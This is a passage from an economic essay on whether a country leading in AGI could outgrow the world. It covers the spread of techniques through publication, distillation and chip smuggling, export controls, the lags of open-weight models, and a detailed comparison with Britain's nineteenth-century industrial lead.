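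Followers have sometimes overtaken the leader. According to the figures Brezis and colleagues give, the Netherlands was richer than Britain in 1700, and Britain was richer than the United States in 1870. They suggest that a leader with high wages and long experience of an old technology may at first see a major new one as worse. A poorer country has less experience to give up and can use its low wages to enter the new industry. Low wages would help little against an automated leader, but a follower might still overtake it by adopting a better generation of machines first, if it had the capital to build them.

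Japan's record also suggests a limit on how fast a follower can copy. The simple catch-up equation needs a c of about 7% to take Japan from 18% to 73% of American income in 29 years. With that value, it predicts that Japan would have grown by more than 30% in 1950, when the gap was widest, and slowed down soon afterwards. Instead, Japan grew quickly for more than two decades and never came close to 30%. South Korea and China managed around 10% a year at their best, and no large country has sustained much more than that for decades. This fits Benhabib and Spiegel's finding that an equation with a ceiling on catch-up matches the data better than one without.

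After AGI, the limit on how fast a follower country can grow might be much higher. Japan and South Korea could train workers and build factories only as fast as people could do the work, so even perfect blueprints would not have let them grow at 30% a year. A follower with its own robots would not have to wait for people. Its limit would depend on how quickly it could get the first robots and how fast they could build more.

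## Could a leader keep AI-made techniques at home?

A leader could try to stay ahead by refusing to sell other countries their first robots, or the AI that designs them. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its techniques from spreading. He isn't sure that either would, because techniques can get out in so many ways.

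### Ways out

A company can help its competitors just by announcing a result. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model gave better answers when it worked longer. Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build, since other researchers then knew the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

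Selling access to a model gives away more. A competitor can ask the model many questions and train a new one on the answers, which AI researchers call distillation. Spies and hackers can steal what the leader refuses to sell, and engineers can take apart any chip, phone or robot it exports. Davidson thinks it would be unrealistic to stop another country from getting even one copy.

The leader's own companies would make the problem worse. If a foreign sale earns an American company $1 billion but shortens the American lead, the company keeps all the money and bears almost none of the loss from the shorter lead. The government would have to block many such sales, which would lower American output in the short run but raise the country's eventual share of world output.

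The pressure to sell would be especially high if AGI arrived while robots were still scarce. The United States would have an enormous supply of cognitive labour, but most of the workers, machines and raw materials that make it valuable are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs German workers on how to build robots with their existing machines, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. German engineers could study the new machines without importing them. If the United States had 26% of the world's factories and robots multiplied equally fast everywhere, 74% of every generation of robots would be abroad. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if it has a big lead in AI.

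The leader's AI companies might still control what those engineers learn. Davidson suggests they could instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy new technologies, so a German company might own a factory it couldn't run without American help. The example also matters less if robots multiply very quickly, because the leader would then need foreign workers and factories only briefly.

### Human spies and superhuman research

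Kokotajlo thinks the leader's secrets would be much safer. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and spying would speed up only a little, because they would still depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but needed four more years to build its own bomb. (Much of that time went on getting uranium and building plants, so better spies might not have shortened it much.)

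He made the same argument in reply to Davidson's essay. Suppose a foreign company needs a year to take a product apart, work out how it was made and build a copy. If the leader advances at 100 times the normal speed, it makes a century of progress in that year, so the copy is obsolete before it goes on sale.

Kokotajlo also expects spying to get harder. Once AI does all the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, so foreign governments have nobody to recruit. It would be easier for a company to stop its AI systems from leaking secrets than to silence the staff of an entire industry, and better AI would help it keep hackers out. Davidson agrees about spies and hackers, but he thinks they account for only a small part of the spread of techniques and that publishing and selling matter more.

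Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues, such as the finished product. They disagreed because Kokotajlo had assumed superintelligent AI in one country and unaided people in the others, while Davidson had assumed that every country had powerful AI. Kokotajlo then accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, techniques might spread almost 100 times faster too. In that case, the leader's head start in years would shrink as growth sped up, and the gap in output need not widen.

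The dispute therefore depends on which AI the followers can use. German companies might have only Chinese AI that was six months behind. Davidson estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He conceded that with a gap that large, Germany might well copy too slowly to catch up.

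German companies might instead buy American AI. If two American companies had equally good systems, competition would push them to sell to Germans for almost any purpose, including copying American products. If one company had the best AI but other American firms used it to invent the products, the AI company would still profit from selling to German copiers, and the US government would have to intervene to protect the inventors. An AI company would have a strong reason of its own to refuse to sell to copiers only if it had a monopoly on the best AI and also invented the products.

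Kokotajlo expects something like this last case. The leading company would use its best AI itself and sell its second-best, which foreign customers would buy because everything else was far worse. The company would then earn money abroad without giving away its most advanced system. But customers could use the second-best system to copy products, so the strategy protects the lead only if the best system is much better than the second-best.

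### If software progress slows first

Davidson points out that rapid software improvement must eventually slow. Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and if factories needed many more years to multiply, Germany would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo agrees that in that case followers could catch up or come close. But he expects the software and factory booms to overlap, so the leader would have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity before the followers' AI caught up.

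The table gives a rough idea of what this would take if the leader starts with 26% of the world's productive capital and the followers' capital doesn't grow until their AI is as good as the leader's.

| Leader's capital doubles every | Share after a 3-month lead | After a 6-month lead | After a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Three months | 41% | 58% | 85% |
| Month | 74% | 96% | 99.9% |

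Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AGI would be about a year. At that rate, none of these leads produces a majority. He thinks it is hard to know whether the doubling time would fall below three months soon after the software boom ended. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something as advanced as microscopic robots in under three months. Much of their disagreement about secrecy is therefore about how quickly machines could build more machines.

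Foreign companies could also use the time to bargain. A leader six months ahead would want the help of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. It could therefore demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to supply a new manufacturer. Davidson replies that supplying a new manufacturer would take many months, because ASML built its factories with many years' worth of those suppliers' output. If the leader kept all its rivals' AI behind for years, by sabotage for example, ASML would have to wait too long for another partner. Davidson thinks this may be Kokotajlo's best argument.

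### How far behind are followers now?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how far behind a follower has to be if it can get enough chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

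The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In May it had put the overall lag at four months, compared with about three in October 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that developers may partly tune open models to tests they can see.

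None of these estimates shows a lead getting steadily longer. But they may understate the lead, because they compare only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that a company may have reached the same scores earlier with a private model. If the leader kept its best AI at home, as Kokotajlo expects, its real lead would be longer than the published estimates.

A lead as short as today's wouldn't make much difference. If American output grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world's by 3% during the lag, the American share of world output would rise from 26% to 27% after three months and to 29% after seven. A lead of that length would be decisive only if output doubled every few weeks.

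The leading American companies have tried to stop distillation, with some help from the government. In *Chinese models went quiet for two months. Has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) describes warnings from three American security agencies, OpenAI's first public report on its countermeasures, and further complaints from Anthropic. Chinese companies released few notable models in the two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and some observers concluded that they couldn't advance without copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which counts against the idea that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation. But one model can't show whether the defences slowed Chinese companies, especially as Moonshot may have had other American outputs to learn from.

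### Having a model and using it

A follower can have the same model as the leader and still produce far less with it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, divided each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 in Singapore, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Use per person was generally higher in richer countries. The index leaves out people who use other companies' models, but that probably doesn't explain all of a gap this wide.

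Conversations with AI aren't the same as economic output either, and companies use AI differently from individuals. Appel and colleagues found that companies with complex tasks may first need to modernise their data and reorganise their work to give the AI the information it needs. Companies using robots would also need suppliers and electricity. A follower might therefore get a model three months after the leader but need three more years to automate its factories. With the growth rates above, a three-year lag in production would raise the American share to 41%.

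The leader can also be slow to adopt new techniques. The United States accounted for 21.6% of all Claude use, more than any other country, but the top five countries per working-age person were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. A rich follower could in principle make up for a slightly worse model by using it more widely. With earlier technologies, too, most countries eventually got a new technique but differed greatly in how heavily they used it.

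### What American chip controls have done

A government can also hold followers back by denying them the chips they need to train and run AI, even if they know how to build it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company could rent time on chips it couldn't legally buy.

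In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule is meant to make it harder for companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, to train advanced AI on American chips. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training their models in China and running them abroad.

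The earlier controls leaked. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, ended up in China. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records only where it first ships them, so servers that reach China through Malaysia count as trade between the two only in China's figures. Such gaps are common in trade data, and these figures include ordinary servers. But shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000–450,000, which SemiAnalysis thinks only AI systems could explain.

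Even so, the controls seem to have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its models. China has received only about a tenth of the AI computing power added since 2022, but its best open model is about three months behind. The controls may still have held back Chinese models, which might otherwise have been level with American ones. A chip shortage may also matter more later, when the number of AI workers a country can run depends on how many chips it has. In Sytsma's RAND simulations, the follower restricted the leader's hardware instead, and the restrictions worked much better when technology didn't improve itself.

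### The cost of withholding sales

The latest rule affected trade within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is a large sum for the companies involved but only about 0.04% of American GDP, and some of the delayed business may still go ahead.

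Refusing to sell AI itself to foreigners would cost far more. Nearly four fifths of Claude conversations take place outside the United States, though not all of those users pay. After AGI, a ban on foreign sales would also deprive American companies of most of the income they could earn by combining their AI with foreign factories. They would have strong reasons to lobby against the ban or look for ways around it.

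Foreign customers would also turn to other suppliers. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot charges half as much as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, a model that did only slightly better on one widely used index. If American companies stopped selling abroad tomorrow, Moonshot would gain customers and most followers would lose little. But Appel and colleagues found that businesses seem to care more about what a model can do than about what it costs, so a cheap Chinese model would be a poor substitute if the leader's AI were years ahead. Withholding AI therefore works best once the lead is already long, which is also when foreign sales would be most profitable.

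### Who could keep the others out?

The United States isn't united enough at present to make this effort. The administration was divided over how to regulate foreign sales even when the chip rule came out, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Many Americans would also object on principle. Davidson argues that cutting off other democracies and making everyone poorer in the short run would conflict with the value they place on freedom and prosperity.

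An alliance against authoritarian countries would have a clearer motive, and Davidson thinks this is the most likely way for a group to stop techniques from spreading. The United States and its allies could extend the present chip controls to AGI, or China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead. But every added member makes the bloc richer and gives techniques another way to leak. The American government already treats Singapore, a close partner, as a likely route for chips to reach China.

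A small group that seized power in the leading country could act with more unity. Davidson suggests that such a group might want power for its own sake and could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. It would have less need to win over companies or voters, and could stop the sales that helped followers. But it would lose the foreign income from those sales, and it couldn't take back the models and machines that followers already had.

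Members of a bloc might also fear that once it succeeds, a majority of them could exclude the rest. Besides shared ideology and government power, Davidson gives two reasons this fear might not stop them. Some members might accept the risk, as people do when they stage a coup even though it makes a later coup against them more likely. AI might also help members make binding promises not to split again.

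If members are of equal size and all think ahead, a bloc with the right number of members could hold together even without binding promises. In a bloc of three, any two can exclude the third. In a bloc of four, excluding one member would take the other three, but one of those three would then be at risk from the other two and should refuse, so the four stay together. The same reasoning makes blocs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 stable. Out of Davidson's 100 people, a bloc of 64 could therefore exclude the other 36 without then splitting. Fear of the precedent would make the winning bloc larger than 51, but it wouldn't protect the people left out.

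The problem is worse for America's allies because countries differ in size. The United States produces nearly half of the bloc's output. If it automated first, its share could pass half, and it could then exclude all the others without any partner's help. Allies that expected this would have good reason to keep their own AI companies and chip suppliers, and to keep trading with countries outside the bloc.

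## How large was Britain's industrial lead, and why did it end?

Nineteenth-century Britain is the nearest thing to a precedent for one country outgrowing the rest of the world. It industrialised first, stayed well ahead of its neighbours for decades, and tried to stop them from learning its techniques. The size of its lead depends heavily on the measure used.

### A large share of industry, a small share of output

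In 1850 Britain had 1.8% of the world's people but mined two thirds of the world's coal and made half of the world's iron and half of its cotton textiles (Clark 2004, *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860*). Britain's share of all manufacturing was much smaller, because most of the world still made things by hand. The shares of world manufacturing in the table come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and match the economic historian Paul Bairoch's 1982 estimates.

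| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Britain never made as much as a quarter of the world's manufactures, and by 1900 the United States made more. Britain's lead looks larger when measured per person. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reproduces Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. In 1860 Britain stood at 64, Belgium at 28, the United States at 21, Germany at 15 and China at 4.

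Britain's share of world output was smaller still. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that it peaked at around 9% in the late nineteenth century. According to figures quoted on the blog rfmcdonald, the British economy in 1850 was about half the size of India's and a quarter the size of China's.

Britain could dominate industry with so little of the world's output because industry was a small part of the world economy. In *Made in America?*, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008) assume in their model of world trade that people outside Britain and North America spent three quarters of their income on farm products and only about 7% on textiles, iron, steel and coal. At those proportions, half of the world's production of these industrial goods would be only about 3.5% of world output.

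All of these figures are uncertain. Britain's share of world output depends partly on what China and India produced, and historians have far fewer records for Asia. Bolt and van Zanden, who maintain Maddison's estimates as the Maddison Project, grade the data from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (rough proxies). Western Europe gets a 3 for 1820 and a 2 for 1870, while South and South-East Asia get a 4 in both years. Britain's share in 1870 would be 7.6% if output elsewhere was 20% higher than Maddison estimated, and 11% if it was 20% lower.

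Even the cotton figure is doubtful. Clark claims that Britain made half of the world's cotton textiles, but the 2008 model he co-wrote implies that the rest of the world's cotton industry was nearly five times as large as England's. The most likely explanation is that the higher British share excludes much of the cloth that Indian and Chinese households made by hand.

Historians also disagree about whether Britain was ever much richer than the United States. Older estimates put Britain ahead in output per head until the early twentieth century. In 2003, Marianne Ward and John Devereux argued that the United States was already ahead in the 1870s, but the economic historian Stephen Broadberry disputed this (Our World in Data, 2025). In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2024) adjusted their series using a new comparison of the two countries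 for 1909. Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* explains that in the adjusted series, the two countries were level until about 1870, when the United States pulled away. So Britain may have had no income lead over its largest future rival even at the height of its industrial lead.

### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, according to a footnote to the Forethought essay. Davidson bases his figure of about 70% for the American share on this rise, which he places during the Industrial Revolution, but well over half of those four centuries had passed before the Industrial Revolution began.

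Maddison's figures date the rise more closely and separate population from income. A country's share of world output is its share of world population multiplied by its output per head relative to the world average. The table includes Ireland, so its population shares are higher than Clark's.

| Year | Share of world population | Output per head (world average = 1) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
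| 1500 | 0.9% | 1.3 | 1.1% |
| 1700 | 1.4% | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| 1820 | 2.0% | 2.6 | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 9.0% |
| 1913 | 2.5% | 3.2 | 8.2% |

These are Maddison's own estimates, and newer research would change them somewhat. The latest Maddison Project release, from 2023, which Our World in Data presents in *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024), takes its British figures for 1700 to 1870 from work by Broadberry and others. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* puts growth per head in those years at 0.48% a year, which multiplies income per head by 2.3 instead of Maddison's 2.6 and makes the rise in Britain's share a little smaller. Research on China would make the rise larger. Bolt and van Zanden report that two teams found Chinese income per head fell by about a third in the eighteenth century, so China was probably richer in 1700 than Maddison thought and Britain's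 share that year was lower.

On Maddison's figures, Britain's share of world output roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. Between 1760 and 1860, the usual dates for the Industrial Revolution, it only about doubled, from around 4% to around 8%. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor as Britain's did between 1760 and 1860, the American share would reach about 42%. If it rose by the same factor as Britain's did between 1700 and 1870, the share would be just over half.

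About half of the rise in Britain's share of world output after 1700 came from population growth. The population of Britain and Ireland more than tripled by 1870, while the world's doubled. Income per head rose about 1.9-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative rise in American income per head, without faster population growth, would take the American share of world output to only 39%.

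*What made Britannia great?* (Clark, 2006) gives population even more of the credit. It compares real wages in England, Ireland and the Netherlands, and argues that Britain was richer than its competitors before the Industrial Revolution rather than because of it, and that its power grew because its population did. However, Britain could hardly have supported so many more people with the techniques of the 1760s. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) estimates that without better techniques, the same growth in workforce and capital would have left each person almost 20% worse off, because the amount of farmland was fixed.

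Davidson could reasonably reply that population growth belongs in the comparison, since an automated economy can add machine workers much faster than Britain added people. But the argument would then depend on how fast machines can multiply, and Britain's share of world output in 1870 is not evidence about that.

### A revolution at 2% a year

Britain's economy grew by less than 2% a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Historians once accepted Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's estimate that output grew by about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered this to about 2%, mainly because Deane and Cole had given too much weight to the few booming industries. Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, starts from the revised figures to explain where the growth came from.

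Cotton was the most spectacular of the booming industries. By Clark's figures, British mills used 2.6 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760 and 621 million in 1850, and their use grew by 7.5% a year up to 1800 and 5% a year afterwards. But cotton made up only about 8% of national output in 1812, and an industry of that size growing by 5% a year adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth. Farming, building and domestic service changed slowly. Income per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, or about 0.4% a year.

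Britain's output grew fastest relative to the rest of the world's between 1820 and 1870, when it grew about 1.2% a year faster. An economy growing by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3% would increase its relative output by the same amount in two and a half years. Germany and the United States had decades to hire British mechanics, lay railways and train engineers, so British history is weak evidence that followers could respond in time to such rapid growth.

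### Who gained from cheap cotton?

In 1784 a pound of cotton yarn cost 11 shillings, of which 9 went on manufacturing and the rest on raw cotton. By 1832 it cost one shilling, of which less than half went on manufacturing. Clark calculates that turning a pound of cotton into yarn cost the equivalent of a week's wages for an unskilled labourer in 1784, and less than three hours' wages in 1832.

British mills competed, so most of the cost savings went to buyers, many of them abroad. By 1860 Britain exported 65% of its cotton goods, 40% of its linen and 38% of its woollens. If buyers received all the savings in proportion to what they bought, foreigners got about two thirds of the benefit of British progress in cotton.

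Britain's terms of trade therefore fell by roughly half between about 1800 and the 1850s, according to the standard index, which the historian Albert Imlah published in 1958. At the old prices, the same exports would have bought twice as many imports. If imports came to a fifth of national income by the 1850s, the fall cost Britain up to a fifth of its income each year. The true cost was lower, because foreigners would have bought far less cloth at the old prices.

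Clark and colleagues conclude that Britain passed a substantial share of its productivity gains to the rest of the world through cheaper manufactures. But Britain was no worse off for having made its progress mostly in export industries. In their 2014 model, the actual pattern of progress, with cotton far ahead of everything else, raised British living standards by about 50%. The same average progress spread evenly across industries would have raised them almost exactly as much.

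Foreign producers fared worse than foreign consumers. British yarn replaced hand-spun yarn even in India, where wages were about a sixth of British wages. By 1850, according to Clark, cotton spinning survived only in countries such as the United States that taxed British imports. India could not tax them, because Britain ruled it and imposed free trade. British governments also used force or the threat of it to open markets in Persia, Egypt and China. The precedent is therefore less peaceful than the one Davidson has in mind. Clark and colleagues think the navy mattered a great deal. They estimate that if a victorious France had cut Britain off from overseas trade, British incomes would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%.

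Industrial success also made Britain more dependent on other countries. To measure this, Clark and colleagues modelled the world as Britain, North America and everywhere else, then cut the land, labour and capital of the other two regions by 95%, which nearly ends trade. This would have lowered British living standards by 3–4% in the 1760s and by 25–30% in the 1850s. Even in the 1850s, losing North America alone would have reduced living standards by less than 4%, because places such as India, Egypt and Brazil could have supplied cotton instead.

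Population growth did more than new techniques to raise the cost of losing trade. British farms couldn't feed the extra people, so the country had to import food and export manufactures to pay for it. Uneven technical progress also raised the cost by concentrating British industry on a few products sold mostly abroad. The estimated cost would fall to about 7% if buyers could very easily swap British for foreign goods outside the main industries, but Clark and colleagues reasonably dismiss that case because few of those goods were traded internationally.

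Britain's experience casts some doubt on the idea that a leader could pull away by trading less. A leader with plenty of robots wouldn't have Britain's growing need for food, but it might have a growing need for copper and other minerals. And if AI improved software much faster than it improved mining or machine-building, the leader would specialise as Britain did and lose more if it stopped trading.

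### Banning emigrants and machines

Parliament spent more than a century trying to keep British techniques at home. In 1719 it banned craftsmen from emigrating to France or other rivals and set penalties for enticing them to leave. Ministers then worried mostly about iron founders and watchmakers, according to a book extract from the publisher Grove Atlantic, but after about 1750 foreign spies mainly targeted textile machinery. John Holker, a Manchester-born supporter of the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades recruiting English workmen for the French government. Parliament responded with new laws against exporting tools and machines, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*.

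*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) lists Britain's laws against exporting machinery and against the emigration of skilled workers. The first to cover textiles dates from 1695. By 1786 the export bans also covered equipment for metalworking, papermaking, glass, pottery and leather, and in 1799 Parliament added penalties for luring coal miners abroad.

The laws were easy to break. Samuel Mearbeck, an emigrant who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he left England without taking a false oath. He replied by paraphrasing a line from the poet Samuel Butler, that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major British ports and could even buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's research.

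Some emigrants could reproduce British machines without smuggling anything. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped build spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was making textile machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his son John later ran one of Europe's largest engineering works there.

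Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843, though officials licensed some exports from 1825. So for almost two decades, a British mechanic could legally move to Belgium and build machines that he couldn't legally ship there. Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. One problem was that British machine makers wanted foreign customers, while British cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors.

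It's hard to say how much the bans delayed anyone. Slater's mill started about 20 years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, but the laws may not explain most of that gap. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's earlier study of the Philadelphia region, attributes the timing of the transfer to market forces and technical constraints as well as to efforts to help or hinder it.

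Acquiring a technique was often easier than putting it to use. The French crown paid for demonstrations of the flying shuttle, a British device that let one person weave wide cloth quickly, but Clark notes that the French were very slow to adopt it. Clark and Feenstra similarly conclude in *Technology in the Great Divergence* that poor countries could get the new machines but used them less efficiently.

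### How rivals caught up

Belgium was the first country on the continent to industrialise. It had coal, an old iron industry and British mechanics such as the Cockerills. On Bairoch's index, its industrial output per head doubled from 14 in 1830 to 28 in 1860, and reached 88 in 1913. The United States protected its young industries with tariffs and rose from 21 in 1860 to 126 in 1913, passing Britain's 115. Germany, where a customs union and railways had joined many small markets into one, rose from 15 to 85 over the same period.

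Germany closed most of its gap with Britain in industrial output per head but remained decades behind. In 1880 it had the output per head that Britain had reached in 1830, 50 years earlier. It reached Britain's 1860 level in about 1905, a lag of 45 years. Britain's output per head had risen by only about two thirds in those 45 years, so Germany's was fairly close despite the lag. At 30% annual growth, an economy would grow more than 100,000-fold in 45 years, so the same lag would leave a follower far behind.

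Factories explain only part of the catch-up. Britain had moved most of its workers out of farming early, so it had already made most of the productivity gain from that shift. Around half of American and German workers were still on farms in 1870. Broadberry argues that their later move out of agriculture did more than anything else to help the two countries overtake Britain. If a farm worker produces half as much as a factory worker, cutting the share of workers on farms from 50% to 20% raises a country's output per worker by a fifth, even if no factory or farm improves.

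Asia fell further behind while Germany and America caught up with Britain. On Bairoch's index, industrial output per head fell from 8 to 3 in China and from 7 to 2 in India between 1750 and 1913. Europe and the United States together raised their share of world manufacturing from 23% in 1750 to 86% in 1900. The early industrialisers therefore came to dominate world manufacturing as a group, though it took them 150 years and they ruled or coerced many of the countries that fell behind. Bénétrix and co-authors find that industry in the poorer parts of the world grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, about a century after Britain's peak.

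### Why Britain lost ground

Between 1870 and 1913 output grew by about 1.9% a year in Britain, 2.8% in Germany and 3.9% in the United States, on Maddison's figures. Faster American population growth, much of it from immigration, made up more than half of the gap between Britain and the United States. The usual explanations for British decline therefore have to account only for the gap in growth per head, which was less than a percentage point a year.

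Foreign investment probably had only a small effect on Britain's growth, though critics at the time and since have blamed it for the end of Britain's lead. Britain invested 4–5% of its income abroad in a typical year. This may have given British owners some control over foreign railways and mines, but it did not build British factories. If Britain had invested an extra 4% of its income at home each year and earned a 5% return, its output would have grown about 0.2 percentage points faster per year, a tenth of the gap between Britain and the United States in growth of total output. It would also have lost the income from the foreign assets.

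Poor schooling better explains Britain's decline in some industries than in others. England made elementary schooling compulsory only in 1880, more than a century after Prussia, and Germany trained far more chemists. William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, yet by 1913 German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Poor schooling is a less convincing reason why Britain fell behind the United States, whose advantage lay more in mass-produced goods than in chemistry.

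American manufacturers had cheap raw materials, expensive workers and a home market that by 1913 had twice as many people as Britain's. This gave them good reason to buy machinery and make long runs of standard products. Tariffs also kept out many British goods. Comparisons of factory output suggest that by around 1870 the average American factory worker already produced about twice as much as a British one. Britain still led the United States in industrial output per person then because a larger share of its people worked in factories.

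Other countries also moved faster into steel, electrical goods and cars. British firms kept investing in cotton and ships, where they had skilled workers and established customers. The newer industries grew faster, but the British firms' choice wasn't obviously a mistake, because Britain still built more than half of the world's ships in 1913.

All of these explanations probably contain some truth, but Britain would have lost much of its share even without making any mistakes. In 1870 it produced 9% of world output with 2.5% of the world's people. As other countries learned to use similar techniques, Britain's share of output was bound to fall towards its share of population, and countries with more people were bound to end up with larger industries.

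### What carries over to AI

Britain's cotton trade is a good guide to how competition affects AI prices. Foreigners gained from British cotton because many mills competed to sell it to them, which kept prices down. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI, so its foreign buyers might keep less of the benefit than buyers of British cotton did.

Britain's bans on exporting machinery failed, but a country leading in AI might enforce its controls better. Britain had a weak customs service and few reliable ways to identify offenders abroad. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* points out that many foreign firms now obey American restrictions because they fear the penalties, and that the machines that make chips contain thousands of parts, some of them advanced products in their own right. A spinning jenny was simple enough for a good mechanic to copy. However, a thief who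 copies an AI model does not need to recruit the people who built it.

A partly successful ban would also help an AI leader far more than it would have helped Britain. At the rate Britain pulled ahead between 1820 and 1870, delaying every rival by another 20 years would have raised the ratio of British output to everyone else's by about 27%. A leader growing at 30% a year while its rivals grew at 3% would gain as much from about one year of delay.

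The biggest difference between Britain's lead and an AI-driven one is the role of population. Larger countries overtook Britain partly because they had more workers, an advantage that countries behind the leader would lose under full automation.

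## How should dominance be measured when AI makes services cheap?

Britain's lead was huge in coal and iron but small in total output, and an AI leader's lead would be even harder to measure. If AI made legal advice, diagnosis and software a hundred times cheaper in one country, statisticians using the same data could estimate that country's share of world output at anywhere from half to nearly all.

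### Dollars or purchasing power

To compare countries' output, statisticians have to convert it into one currency. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reproduces IMF forecasts from October 2026, which use market exchange rates. The forecasts for this year are $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, about 25% and 17% of world output.

At PPP the order reverses and China leads, as it did in the World Bank's figures for 2025. Brand Spur's *China Leads Global Economy Rankings As Nigeria Emerges Africa’s Biggest Economy* (2026) cites IMF figures for 2026 that put China's GDP at $43.49 trillion and the United States' at $31.82 trillion. The gap is about as large by either measure. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses the IMF's October 2025 forecasts, puts the United States $11.2 trillion ahead at market rates and $11.7 trillion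 behind at PPP in the same year.

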